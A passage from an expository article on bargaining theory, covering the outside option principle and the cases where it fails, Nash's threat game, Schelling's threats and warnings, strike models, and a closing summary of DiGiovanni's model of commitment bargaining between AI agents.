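This would be right if refusing put the job at risk, but in the game a party that refuses can stay and make the next proposal. She loses time by refusing, and the offer of 40 does not reduce that loss, because she waits one round for the same salary with or without it. Similarly, raising the minimum wage from £8 to £10 protects people who would otherwise earn less than £10, but gives someone on £15 no new argument for a rise.

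The objection has more force when talks can end by accident. A better breakdown payoff then raises a party's share even if the payoff is lower than the share, as in the earlier examples. People who feel bolder with a mediocre alternative may be thinking of breakdown rather than exit. That worry is sensible, since in real negotiations an offended employer might withdraw its offer.

### Comparing the principle with the split-the-difference rule

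The table shows how equally patient parties making rapid offers would divide a total of 1 for two pairs of outside options. In the last column, the outside options are the disagreement payoffs.

| Outside options | Shares under the principle | Shares under the split-the-difference rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.20 |

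The rule gives party 1 more than the principle does in both rows. The party with the better outside option always gets more under the rule than under the principle, as long as the two options add up to less than the total. If party 2's option stays at 0.1, the gap is widest when party 1's option is 0.5, where party 1 still gets only 0.50 under the principle but gets 0.70 under the rule. The gap closes as party 1's option approaches 0.9, where no surplus is left to divide.

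However, a party's share can be more sensitive to its outside option under the principle than under the rule. Each unit added to the option raises the share by half a unit under the rule, whereas under the principle it adds nothing below the threshold and a full unit above it. When party 1's option rises from 0.7 to 0.8, its share rises by 0.10 under the principle and by 0.05 under the rule. If party 2's option doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, party 1 would lose 0.05 in both rows under the rule and nothing under the principle.

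When one party's outside option binds, the other party gets the whole surplus. In the second row, the surplus is 0.2, the total minus the two options of 0.7 and 0.1. Party 1 gets 0.70, the same as it would get by leaving. Party 2 gets 0.30, its own option of 0.1 plus the entire surplus. Under the rule, each would instead gain 0.10. A party with a strong outside option can therefore take most of the total and still be almost indifferent to whether there is a deal.

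Cunyat explains why the holder of an outside option cannot get more than the option is worth. The holder can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other party can always make a final offer first. An offer that matches the outside option is enough to keep the holder, and the other party has no reason to offer more.

Abreu and Manea give an example in which the outside option is a second buyer. A seller owns a good that is worth h to one buyer and a smaller amount, l, to another. She bargains with one buyer at a time and can change buyers after each round. According to the principle, when everyone is patient the price is the larger of h/2 and l. If a painting is worth 100 to one collector and 40 to another, the price is 50, and the second collector has no effect on it. If the painting is worth 70 to the second collector, the price is 70, and the first collector still buys it and gains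 30.

In this model the seller actually has to turn to the second collector sometimes, though the probability of this shrinks to zero as the players become more patient. That small probability is enough to raise the price from 50 to 70. The result holds if nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds. Abreu and Manea show that other prices are possible without this restriction.

### Outside options in Nash's solution

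Economists can still use Nash's solution under this principle. They set the disagreement point at the deadlock payoffs, rule out every deal worth less to either party than leaving, and choose the remaining deal with the largest product of gains.

Suppose both deadlock payoffs are zero, so the product is x(1 − x), where x is party 1's share. With outside options of 0.4 and 0.1, only deals with x between 0.4 and 0.9 remain. The product is largest at x = 0.5, which is in this range, so the parties divide the total equally. With outside options of 0.7 and 0.1, x must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The product falls as x moves further above 0.5, from 0.21 at x = 0.7 to 0.16 at x = 0.8, so the best remaining deal gives party 1 exactly its outside option of 0.7.

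The split-the-difference rule instead keeps all the deals and measures the gains from 0.7 and 0.1, which gives 0.80.

The case in which an outside option has no effect follows directly from Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. An outside option of 0.4 rules out only deals that give party 1 less than 0.4, which the parties would not have chosen anyway. The axiom does not cover a change in the disagreement point, which changes the bargaining problem itself.

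This method also works when the deadlock payoffs are not zero or when utility does not rise in proportion to money. In the earlier strike example, the workers get 60 a day because of their casual earnings, so permanent jobs elsewhere would have to pay more than 60 to affect their wage. The risk-averse party in an earlier example gets only 33⅓ out of 100, so an outside option of 40 is binding and raises its share to 40. The same option would not help a party that could expect half.

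### When the talks may also break down

Muthoo also considers talks that one party can leave and that can break down at random. The solution combines the two earlier results. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, one first calculates each party's share as if nobody could leave, using disagreement payoffs that reflect both deadlock and breakdown. If a party's share is worth less than its outside option, it gets the value of that option instead, and the other party gets the rest.

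The economist's salary depends on what happens to the rival offer after a breakdown. Suppose a hiring freeze might end her talks with the first university and leave it with nothing. If the rival offer would have lapsed by then, leaving her with nothing too, the risk of a freeze gives neither side an advantage. In that case, her salary is the larger of 50 and the value of the rival offer.

But suppose the rival job would still be there after a freeze. The same offer is then both her outside option and her breakdown payoff. Let e be its value, λ the rate at which freezes occur, and ρ the discount rate of both sides. Her disagreement payoff is λe/(λ + ρ), and if she could not leave by choice, her salary would be 50 plus half of that. The table shows her salary when she can also leave, and how large e must be before being able to leave changes her salary.

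| | Rival offer above which leaving matters | Salary with a rival offer of 40 | Salary with a rival offer of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a freeze (λ = 0) | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Equal rates (λ = ρ) | 66.7 | 60 | 70 |
| Freeze rate nine times the discount rate (λ = 9ρ) | 90.9 | 68 | 81.5 |
| Freeze risk alone (ρ = 0) | 100 | 70 | 85 |

The first row shows the outside option principle and the last shows the split-the-difference rule. In the rows between, the rival offer raises her salary through the risk of a freeze, which makes her less likely to do better by leaving. When the risk of a freeze is the only pressure on the two sides to agree, her salary is higher than any rival offer below 100, so the freedom to leave is worth nothing to her.

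In the second row, the breakdown payoff also no longer affects her salary when the rival offer is 70. The risk of a freeze would by itself bring her salary to 67.5, but she can get 70 by leaving, so the university must pay 70. If the rival university would hire her for only 40 after a freeze, because it had filled the better post by then, the 67.5 would fall to 60, but her salary would still be 70.

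## When the principle fails

The proof of the outside option principle assumes that a party can leave only after refusing an offer, that leaving pays a fixed amount, and that both parties know this amount. If any of these assumptions is wrong, an outside option can bring its holder much more than the principle predicts, or less, and can even leave its holder worse off than having no option.

### Leaving after making an offer

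When party 1 can leave only in reply to an offer, party 2 always has a last chance to match the outside option and no reason to offer more. This changes if party 1 can leave after party 2 refuses party 1's offer. Party 1 can then present its offer as final, and party 2 gets nothing if it refuses and party 1 leaves.

Shaked (1994) analyzed this variant in *Opting out*, which he first circulated in 1987. The subtitle contrasts "bazaars", where only the party that has just heard an offer can walk away, with "hi tech" markets, where the party that made the offer can do so. Suppose the total is 1, party 2 has no outside option, and party 1 can take an outside option worth e only right after party 2 refuses party 1's offer.

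If party 2 believes that party 1 will leave, it accepts any offer, and party 1 can keep everything. If party 2 expects party 1 to stay, the threat has no effect. Party 1's decision depends on what it would get by staying, which is whatever party 2 offers a round later. Cunyat sets out three cases, which at δ = 0.9 are these:

- If e is below δ²/(1 + δ) = 0.426, party 1 never leaves. By staying it can expect at least Rubinstein's responder share, 0.474, a round later, and that is worth 0.426 today. The option has no effect.
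- If e is above δ² = 0.81, party 1 always leaves. The best it can hope for by staying is to make a successful final offer for the whole total two rounds later, which is worth 0.81 today. Party 1 therefore gets everything when it proposes and 0.9 when party 2 does.
- If e is between 0.426 and 0.81, party 1's final offer is believable in some equilibria and not in others.

Suppose e is 0.5 in the last case. In one equilibrium, party 2 will offer party 1 0.556 in the next round. This is worth 0.5 today, so party 1 is willing to stay, and party 2 can safely ignore a "final" offer. In another equilibrium, party 2 expects party 1 to leave. If party 1 stays instead, both treat its final offers as bluffs from then on, and it gets only 0.556 in the next round. Staying is again worth 0.5, so party 1 loses nothing by leaving, and party 2 does best to accept whatever party 1 proposes.

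The total, the option and the discount factor are the same in both equilibria. Only the parties' expectations differ, and they determine how much party 1 gets. When party 2 makes the first offer, party 1's share can be anything from 0.556 to 0.9. Party 2 does not offer less than 0.556 because a lower offer would lead both parties to expect party 1 to carry out its next threat.

In Shaked's variant, the principle holds only for options too small to bind, although Cunyat counts the variant as a case in which it holds. As offers become more rapid, the two thresholds approach 1/2 and 1. An option worth less than half the total still changes nothing, as the principle predicts. But a player whose option is worth more than half gets at least the option's value and possibly the whole total, whereas the principle predicts exactly the option's value.

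*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* reaches the same kind of result for a worker who has a better offer from another firm and can leave after any refusal, whoever made the proposal. If both sides are patient enough, any wage between the outside offer and the entire net surplus is possible. The worker may also leave, which never happens under the principle. Watson's (2020) *On the outside-option principle with one-sided options* connects options that only one party has with the hold-up problem, in which one party invests in a relationship and the other then bargains for part of the return.

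### When both parties can leave at any time

The range of possible divisions is wider still if both parties can leave after any refusal. Ponsatí and Sákovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, show that many divisions are then possible even if both outside options are worth nothing, and that some equilibria involve long delays.

A party can credibly threaten to leave for nothing because the other party may make the same threat if it stays. Suppose party 2 has refused party 1's final offer. If party 1 stays, party 2 makes the next offer and may declare that one final. Party 1 would then get no more than its outside option, a round later, so it may as well leave now. The same reasoning makes party 2's final offer credible.

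If the outside options e₁ and e₂ are not too large, party 1, who proposes first, can get any share from 1 − δ(1 − e₁) to 1 − e₂. When both options are zero and δ is 0.9, this range runs from 0.1 to 1. As offers become more rapid, the range comes to include every division that gives each party at least what it could get by leaving. The table shows party 1's possible shares when offers are rapid and party 2's outside option is worth nothing.

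| Who can leave, and when | Party 1's option is 0.4 | Party 1's option is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Either party, after refusing an offer | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Party 1 only, after party 2 refuses its offer | 0.50 | 0.70 to 1 |
| Either party, after any refusal | 0.40 to 1 | 0.70 to 1 |

In the last row, an option of 0.4 no longer guarantees party 1 half the total, because party 2 can make final offers too.

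The result for worthless options is fragile. A party that leaves and gets nothing is only indifferent between leaving and staying, so if leaving had even a small cost for both parties, they would stay and Rubinstein's division would return. Such a cost does not restore that division when each party's option is worth more than the cost of taking it.

How much this matters depends on how quickly a party can leave. A worker who walks out of a wage meeting can still answer the phone that evening, so the employer has time to improve its offer before the worker takes another job. The principle's rule about who may leave fits this case well. Shaked's variant fits cases where a party's exit takes effect before the other party can reply.

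### Options that come and go

A party may also be unable to leave whenever it likes. Ponsati and Sákovics (2001), in *Randomly available outside options in bargaining*, study talks in which chance decides after each refusal whether the parties can leave. If the options have an intermediate value, a continuous range of outcomes is again possible, including delayed agreements.

If the options are valuable enough, delay can be efficient. For example, suppose two parties can share 100, but after each refusal party 1 has an even chance of being able to leave for 150. At δ = 0.9, waiting is worth about 136 to party 1, more than the 100 the parties could share by agreeing. Party 1 waits because it hopes to use the option, not as a threat. Ponsati and Sákovics also find cases in which the parties lose by agreeing too early.

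The value of leaving can also depend on the date, as in a model by Rubio that Cunyat describes. In that model, one party can leave only after refusing an offer. That party's option affects the deal if it will be worth more than Rubinstein's responder share at any date when the party can leave, even if it is worthless now.

Cunyat also discusses a model, based on work by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, in which each serious offer improves the other party's outside option, as it might if an arbitrator would later treat earlier offers as concessions. Parties therefore begin with offers that they do not expect the other party to accept, and agreement comes late.

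Some outside options require the consent of both parties. *Going alone together* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004) gives divorce, inheritance and arbitration as examples. A party cannot threaten to take such an option on its own, however much it would gain, so the simple version of the principle does not apply.

### When the alternative is another buyer

In practice an outside option is often a deal with someone else, which the holder also has to bargain over, as the seller does in the two-buyer model of Abreu and Manea. In each round, a coin toss decides whether the seller or her chosen buyer proposes a price.

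Suppose the good is worth 1.5 to the high buyer and 1 to the low buyer. If the high buyer were the only buyer, he would pay 0.75. Selling to the low buyer is therefore a binding outside option for the seller, and the principle predicts that the high buyer gets the good at a price close to 1.

This is correct if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds. In that case, at δ = 0.99, the seller turns to the low buyer about 1 per cent of the time and expects a price of about 0.99. The low buyer accepts this poor deal because, if he refuses, the seller will almost certainly sell to the high buyer next. But if behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, any price from 0.75 to 1.5 can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

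Prices below 1 arise when the seller is loyal, meaning that she nearly always returns to the same buyer after a failed round. At δ = 0.99, there is an equilibrium in which she returns to the high buyer with probability 0.999 and to the low buyer with probability 0.97, and expects a price of 0.80. Each buyer knows that he probably won't lose the good by refusing an offer, so he bargains almost as if he had no rival.

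The seller cannot do better by switching buyers, because the other buyer would also expect her to stay with him once they started talking. She expects 0.80 from either buyer, so she has no reason to change her behaviour. At the lowest price, 0.75, she gets no benefit from having a second buyer.

**Prices above 1** come from a threat of delay. If the high buyer refuses the seller's offer, she spends the next T rounds in fruitless talks with the low buyer before coming back. If she refuses the high buyer's offer, they simply continue in the next round. A refusal thus costs him T + 1 rounds and costs her only one. As everyone becomes patient, her price approaches

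1.5 × (T + 1)/(T + 2).

The price is 1.125 when T = 2 and 1.35 when T = 8. The formula is the same as Rubinstein's for a buyer who is T + 1 times as impatient as the seller. The seller is willing to carry out the threat because going back to the high buyer early would get her a price of about 1, so she does better to wait for the higher price.

In related equilibria the delay actually happens, and it can waste almost a third of the good's value. In others the seller sometimes sells to the low buyer, who values the good less.

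The threat of delay can work even when the second buyer's valuation is too low to bind. In the earlier example of a painting worth 100 to one collector and 40 to another, the principle predicts a price of 50, but any price from 50 to 100 is possible. The seller can make the first collector wait by talking to the second, even if the second would not pay much.

### Restoring the prediction

Abreu and Manea propose two conditions that exclude these equilibria without requiring everyone to ignore the past.

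The first condition limits loyalty by capping how much a failed round with a buyer can multiply the odds that he, rather than his rival, eventually gets the good. The cap is a fixed number and may be large. In the equilibrium with a price of 0.80, the odds that the high buyer gets the good are 1 to 32 when the seller has last talked to the low buyer. If she then talks to the high buyer and fails to agree, the odds rise to 692 to 1, a factor of about 22,000. With the cap in place, the price cannot stay below 1 as everyone becomes patient.

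Under the second condition, the seller's prospects may improve after a failed round, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. This rules out the threat of delay, in which she visits the low buyer without wanting to reach a deal. Together, the two conditions bring the price back to 1 and ensure that the high buyer almost certainly gets the good. Neither condition is enough alone, since the loyal seller meets the second and the delaying seller meets the first.

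Abreu and Manea leave it to researchers to judge whether the conditions suit a particular market. The second condition seems easier to accept, because the seller and the high buyer could both gain by agreeing to skip the rest of the threatened delay, and it is hard to see why they would not. Loyalty is more realistic than such a delay. A manufacturer that has dealt with one supplier for years may well go back to it after a quarrel, so a rival supplier may strengthen the manufacturer's bargaining position less than the principle suggests.

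The outcome also depends on how the seller meets buyers. If chance decides which buyer she meets in each round, she cannot avoid the high buyer for long, so that threat disappears and the price of the painting is 50 in every equilibrium. When the buyers' values are 1.5 and 1, however, chance meetings still allow prices close to 1.5, and also an equilibrium in which the seller expects about 0.96. She can never get less than 0.875.

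Under another rule, a buyer who refuses an offer automatically makes the next one. He can then delay a sale to his rival, so the high buyer never has to pay more than 0.75. The seller's alternative is as valuable as before, but she cannot turn to it in time.

### When nobody else knows what the alternative is worth

So far both parties have known what each could get elsewhere. In practice, a job applicant may exaggerate a rival offer, and a state may not know what another expects a war to cost. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, ask whether the deal can still reflect what each party could get elsewhere.

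Van Damme and Lang study a model in which everyone knows what each possible agreement is worth to each party, but only the party itself knows what it would get without one. Everyone also knows that some agreement would be better for both parties than none. They call bargaining efficient if the parties always reach an agreement and no other agreement would be better for both. They show that, under fairly general conditions, a party's expected payoff from efficient bargaining cannot depend on what it would get without an agreement.

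The reason is easiest to see when the two parties' alternatives are statistically independent, meaning that neither gives any information about the other. Suppose that party 1's alternative is either 0.4 or 0.7, and that claiming 0.7 would bring it a better deal. If the parties always agree, party 1 never has to take its alternative, so it can claim 0.7 without risk when the truth is 0.4. Party 2 knows this and has no reason to respond to the claim.

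Van Damme and Lang proved that correlation between the parties' alternatives does not help if every combination of alternatives is possible and the parties can trade utility at a constant rate, as they can when they value money in proportion to its amount and can pay each other. They had expected correlation to help, because if party 1 tends to have a good alternative when party 2 has a bad one, party 2 can judge from its own position whether party 1's claim is likely to be true. The result can fail when the alternatives are correlated and the rate is not constant.

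In one of their examples, two people must decide which of them gets a dollar. If they cannot agree, each gets 25 cents. They can agree to a lottery for the dollar, and the more a person dislikes risk, the more attractive the certain 25 cents is by comparison. Suppose the first person values the 25 cents as much as a 40 per cent chance of the dollar, and the second values it as much as a 25 per cent chance. If both knew this, Nash's solution would give the first person a 57.5 per cent chance of the dollar. If their attitudes to risk are private, but both are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, any efficient method that treats them alike must give each a 50 per cent chance.

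Van Damme and Lang's result conflicts with popular advice. In the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury say that a negotiator's power depends mainly on how attractive their best alternative is. The result implies that a better alternative may not bring better terms if the other party cannot verify it, unless the parties accept some risk of failing to agree.

A party that doesn't know the value of the other's outside option often does better by risking a low offer. Suppose the parties are dividing a total of 1, and party 1's outside option is worth either 0.4 or 0.7. Party 2 can make a single final offer and would get 0.1 if party 1 left. Party 1 will always accept 0.7, which leaves party 2 with 0.3. If party 2 offers 0.4 instead, it keeps 0.6 if party 1 has the weaker option, but party 1 leaves if it has the stronger one. Party 2 therefore does better with the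 low offer whenever it thinks the chance of the weaker option is above 40 per cent. If party 1 turns out to have the stronger option, it leaves and takes the 0.7, and the surplus from the deal is lost.

A similar result appears in *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), where a buyer privately knows both what the good is worth to him and what he could get elsewhere, and either side might be committed to a fixed price. When there are many possible kinds of buyer and such commitment is very unlikely, the seller chooses one price, and the buyer either accepts it at once or leaves. A buyer with an unusually good alternative can leave and take it, but it does not get him a lower price.

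### Options that hurt their holders

With full information, an extra option seems never to hurt the bargainer who has it. Abreu and Manea prove, for instance, that a second buyer never lowers the seller's expected payoff below what she would get from the high buyer alone. When information is private, an extra option can reduce the payoff of the bargainer who has it.

Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values her good. Without an outside option, a buyer with a low valuation can prove it by waiting a long time before responding. A buyer who values the good highly loses more by waiting, so he prefers to accept a high price immediately.

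Now suppose the seller can end the talks and sell on the spot market. She might not wait through a long delay, so the low-value buyer can no longer use one to prove that his valuation is low. If high-value buyers all accepted at once, any refusal would show that the buyer's valuation was low, and the seller would soon cut her price. A high-value buyer would then gain by refusing too. So some of them must hold out, and the seller ends up with less than she would without the spot market.

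A buyer's outside option can also hurt him. Suppose a seller can keep changing her price and does not know the buyer's valuation. If the buyer has no outside option, he can wait for her to lower the price, and she may have to sell for little more than the lowest valuation. In theory, an outside option worth almost nothing to the buyer is enough to keep the price from falling. Among the buyers who might wait, the one with the lowest valuation can expect a later price that leaves him no better off than his outside option, so he would rather leave now. The same then applies to the buyer with the next lowest valuation, and so on until nobody waits. The seller no longer has a reason to cut her price and can charge the monopoly price.

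Chang and Kim show that this argument fails if even a tiny fraction of buyers optimistically believe that sellers sometimes reduce their prices. This is a good reason to doubt that worthless options do so much harm in real markets. Wickelgren's case does not depend on an almost worthless option, and it seems more relevant to a seller who would do better if she could promise to keep bargaining.

### When to rely on the principle

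The principle is a reasonable guide if these conditions hold:

- A party can leave only in reply to an offer, or slowly enough for the other party to make a better one first.
- The option stays available during the talks, and its value does not change with time or with the offers made.
- If the option is a deal with someone else, its holder can turn to that person promptly, is not expected to return to the same partner after every failure, and does not start talks in the hope that they will fail.
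- Both parties know what each could get by leaving and what an agreement is worth to each of them.
- Neither party can choose to impose costs on the other during the talks, as a union can by striking, and there is little risk that an outside event will end them.

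## Threats a party chooses

A party with another job offer or another buyer would take that alternative for its own benefit if the talks failed. A party can also threaten to do something it would rather not do, because it would hurt the other party. A union that strikes, for example, gives up its members' wages to make the firm lose money.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) calls a promise of this sort a threat. If a party only points out what it would have reason to do anyway, he calls that a warning. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on AI arms races, applies the distinction to states. A state that promises to defend its own territory is giving a warning, while one that promises a nuclear strike if anyone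 attacks its ally is making a threat, because the strike could be ruinous for the state itself.

A binding outside option works as a warning. The economist with a rival offer of 70 would leave if the university offered her 60. The university may doubt that the rival offer exists, but if it knows the offer is real, it has no reason to doubt that she would leave. A party that knows the facts will doubt a threat, however, because the party making it would have no incentive to carry it out. The threat therefore needs a commitment, such as a contract with a penalty for backing down or a step that cannot be reversed. Schelling notes that once a party has changed its own incentives in this way, telling the other party about it is in effect a warning.

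### Nash's threat game

In his 1950 solution, Nash took the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the parties choose it. As Binmore and colleagues describe the game, it has two stages:

1. Each party binds itself to what it will do if they fail to agree.
2. Knowing both threats, the parties bargain in Nash's demand game, which leads to his solution with the threatened payoffs as the disagreement point.

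Suppose the total is 10 and both parties value money in proportion to its amount, so the second stage follows the split-the-difference rule. If failing to agree would leave each party with 3, the surplus is 4 and each gets 5. Now suppose party 1 can commit to a punishment that would leave party 1 with 1 and party 2 with −5. The surplus is then 10 − 1 + 5 = 14. Party 1 gets 1 + 7 = 8, and party 2 gets −5 + 7 = 2.

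Party 1 gains 3 from a punishment that would make it worse off. The reason is clearer if we write its share under the rule as

(T + d₁ − d₂)/2,

where T is the total and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs. Only the difference between d₁ and d₂ affects the split. The punishment would cost party 1 2 and party 2 8, so it raises the difference by 6 and party 1's share by half of that. Any threat that would hurt the other party more than the party making it improves the threatener's share.

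Party 2 may have a threat of its own. Suppose it can bind itself to a punishment that would lower its own payoff by 1 and party 1's by 4, whatever party 1 does.

| Who makes a threat | Disagreement payoffs | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Neither party | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
| Party 1 | 1 and −5 | 8 and 2 |
| Party 2 | −1 and 2 | 3.5 and 6.5 |
| Both parties | −3 and −6 | 6.5 and 3.5 |

Each party does better by making its threat, whether or not the other makes one, so both make threats. Party 1 ends up ahead because its threat does more net harm. Nash proved that the game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement. The parties never carry out their threats in his theory, but if the talks failed, the threats would reduce their combined payoff from 6 to −9.

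All this depends on the first stage, in which the parties bind themselves. Suppose party 1 only announces the punishment. If the talks fail, it gets 3 by doing nothing and 1 by punishing party 2, so it will do nothing. Party 2 can foresee this, so the disagreement payoffs remain 3 and 3, and party 1 gets 5 from the agreement. Party 1 could make its threat credible by depositing 3 with a third party, who would keep the money if the talks failed and party 1 did not punish party 2. Party 1 would then get 0 by doing nothing and 1 by punishing, so it would punish.

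### Demanding a particular deal

Party 1's threat in Nash's game commits it only to what it will do if there is no agreement, and leaves it free to accept any agreement. Schelling was more interested in threats attached to a particular demand, which can win more. If party 1 could commit to punishing party 2 unless it accepted a share of 1, party 2 would accept, because 1 is better than the −5 it would get if punished, and party 1 would get 9 instead of 8.

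The two sorts of threat also differ in how much the harm to the threatener matters. In a 1950s textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had suggested that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the other party more than the threatener. Schelling replied that this comparison is irrelevant, because a party that believes the threat only has to decide whether giving in is better for itself than the punishment.

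Suppose the punishment would leave party 1 with −5 and party 2 with 1. In Nash's game this threat would reduce party 1's share to 2, so party 1 would not make it. But if party 1 could bind itself to carry out the punishment unless party 2 accepted 1.5, party 2 would accept, and party 1 would get 8.5. Schelling seems right about threats that come with a fixed demand. Relative harm matters in Nash's game because the parties still have to bargain after making their threats.

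If both parties can make binding demands, Schelling expects the party that commits first to win. But both may commit, and to incompatible demands. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a model by Vincent Crawford in which parties can back down from their demands, but only by accepting a penalty whose size they do not know when they make them. Talks sometimes fail in this model, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make failure rarer.

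In a long relationship, a party may carry out a threat, such as a strike, without a contract that forces it to, because backing down would affect how others treat it later. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend Nash's theory to parties who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem for them than in Nash's single encounter.

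### Strikes as a choice

In the earlier strike example, the workers were already on strike and the talks determined only when they would return to work. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, let the union decide in every round whether to strike. Hans Haller and Steinar Holden published a similar model in 1990. In both models, the two sides know everything relevant about each other.

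*On equilibrium payoffs in wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time* (Ozkardas and Rusinowska, 2014) models a union and a firm that take turns proposing a new wage while an old contract is still in force. After each refusal, the union either strikes for a round, in which case both sides get nothing, or keeps working at the old wage. If the firm's income before wages is scaled to 1 per round and the old wage is 0.4, a strike costs the union 0.4 and the firm 0.6.

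If nobody expects the union to strike, the wage stays at 0.4. The union could refuse every offer below 0.5, but the firm would be content to keep paying 0.4 in the meantime. If the union had committed to striking after every refusal, both sides would get nothing until they agreed, as in Rubinstein's game, and the wage would be 0.5 with rapid offers.

The union does best by striking only when the firm refuses an offer, and working when it refuses one itself. The firm then gets nothing for a round when it refuses, while the union gets the old wage of 0.4 when it refuses. These payoffs are the same as in the earlier strike example, except that the union gets 0.4 instead of casual earnings of 0.2. By the same formula, at δ = 0.9 the wage is about 0.716 when the union proposes and about 0.684 when the firm does. As rounds get shorter, both approach 0.70, the split-the-difference wage when the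 union's disagreement payoff is 0.4 and the firm's is 0. The union has in effect chosen the disagreement point, as in Nash's threat game, but without a contract that binds it to strike.

The firm believes the strike threat because the union would do worse by not carrying it out. If the union strikes, it loses 0.4 for one round and then gets 0.684 in every later round, a discounted average of 0.9 × 0.684 = 0.616 a round. If it keeps working instead, both sides conclude that it will never strike, and it gets 0.4 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same calculation gives only 0.30 for striking, which is less than 0.4, so the firm can ignore the threat and the wage does not change.

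### Many equilibria and long strikes

A patient union can therefore get 0.4 or 0.7, depending on what the two sides expect of it. Such expectations cannot change the outcome of Rubinstein's game, and Busch and Wen (1995) explain why in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*. In Rubinstein's game, a party accepts any offer at least as good for it as refusing, and nobody can punish it for accepting because acceptance ends the game. The payoffs during disagreement are fixed, so past behaviour cannot change how much a party loses by refusing. Once a party can choose what happens after each refusal, its choice can depend on what has happened before, and the loss from refusing then depends on which pattern of behaviour the parties expect.

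Busch and Wen also show that such choices do not always create many equilibria. In one of their examples, a party can do the other a favour after a refusal. The recipient gains 0.6 and the other party loses 0.2, so the recipient can make up that loss in its next offer and still gain 0.4. This raises the recipient's share from about 0.5 to about 0.7 in one equilibrium when the parties are patient. In another example, the recipient gains 0.9 but the other party loses 1.1. The recipient's gain is too small to make up that loss, and the only equilibrium is the one with Rubinstein's shares.

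The strike model allows a range of wages, which also makes long strikes possible. Suppose rounds are very short, both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and both expect a strike followed by a wage of about 0.57. If the union gives up early, both sides will expect no more strikes, and the union will get 0.4. If the firm tries to settle early, the union will hold out for 0.7, leaving the firm with 0.3. Neither side wants to end the strike early as long as the later deal, after discounting, is worth at least 0.4 to the union and 0.3 to the firm. Both conditions hold until the delay reduces the total value of the agreement below 0.7, so the strike can last about seven years.

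Both sides would prefer to agree on 0.57 immediately, but they don't because each expects the other to treat an early offer as weakness. If the old wage were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the strike could last about ten years. Fernandez and Glazer also concluded that a lower old wage allows a longer strike.

The model shows that full information does not guarantee a quick agreement when one party can choose to hurt the other. But a seven-year strike by two fully informed parties is hard to take seriously as a prediction. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, object that the model has so many equilibria that it predicts almost nothing, and that the complicated strategies behind them are hard to justify in real life. These are fair objections to using the model to forecast wages or strikes.

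Houba and Wen, in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, find that when the two sides in this model differ in patience, both may prefer a delayed agreement to many immediate ones. For example, an impatient firm may value a few more years at the low old wage so much that it will pay a patient union considerably more afterwards.

A party may also be able to threaten harm other than a strike. *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) considers a party that can destroy value during the talks. Suppose party 1 can burn a tenth of whatever remains each time party 2 refuses an offer. At δ = 0.99, party 1 gets about half the total if neither party expects it to burn anything, and about 0.92 of the total if both expect it to burn a tenth after every refusal by party 2. Party 1 has reason to carry out the threat because, if it didn't,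 both would stop expecting it to burn value and its share would fall back to about half.

### Committing before the talks begin

A union has to keep its threat believable in every round, but advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that people cannot, for example by verifiably changing their own goals. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how such systems might bargain. It was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems.

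Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each commits to a program that determines what it will demand and what it will do if the demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni calls these responses to incompatible demands "outside options", but they include starting a conflict as well as leaving the resource alone, so some are threats in Schelling's sense. The programs can respond to each other. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

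Before the agents know each other's final programs, they can make partial commitments, gather information, or prepare in other ways. They can also refuse to learn about each other's commitments. Bob gains from committing to a high demand only if Alice finds out and gives way, so she may cut off communication until she can make her own commitment. In a similar example from Schelling, a gunman is safe from his captives' threats because he does not understand their language. The tactic is risky for Alice because Bob may be doing the same.

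DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that they interact only two at a time. He does not assume that they commit simultaneously or correctly guess what the other will do. His main conclusion so far is that the agents need not play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's program is the best reply to the other's. If Alice commits to demanding 50 per cent and Bob to demanding 70 per cent, each may have made a reasonable guess about the other, but both must carry out whatever they committed to do if bargaining failed.

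This conclusion follows almost directly from dropping the assumption that the agents guess correctly, and DiGiovanni leaves the model's other implications to later work. It is still an important difference from Nash's threat game, where the parties commit to punishments but can always avoid them by agreeing. Agents that also commit to demands may be unable to avoid the punishments, and perfect credibility then makes the outcome worse.

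DiGiovanni mentions surrogate goals as one remedy. An agent would come to care about something harmless, such as whether someone destroys a worthless object, as much as it cares about its real goals. Others could then threaten the object instead, and less would be lost if they carried out the threat.

### Threats between value systems

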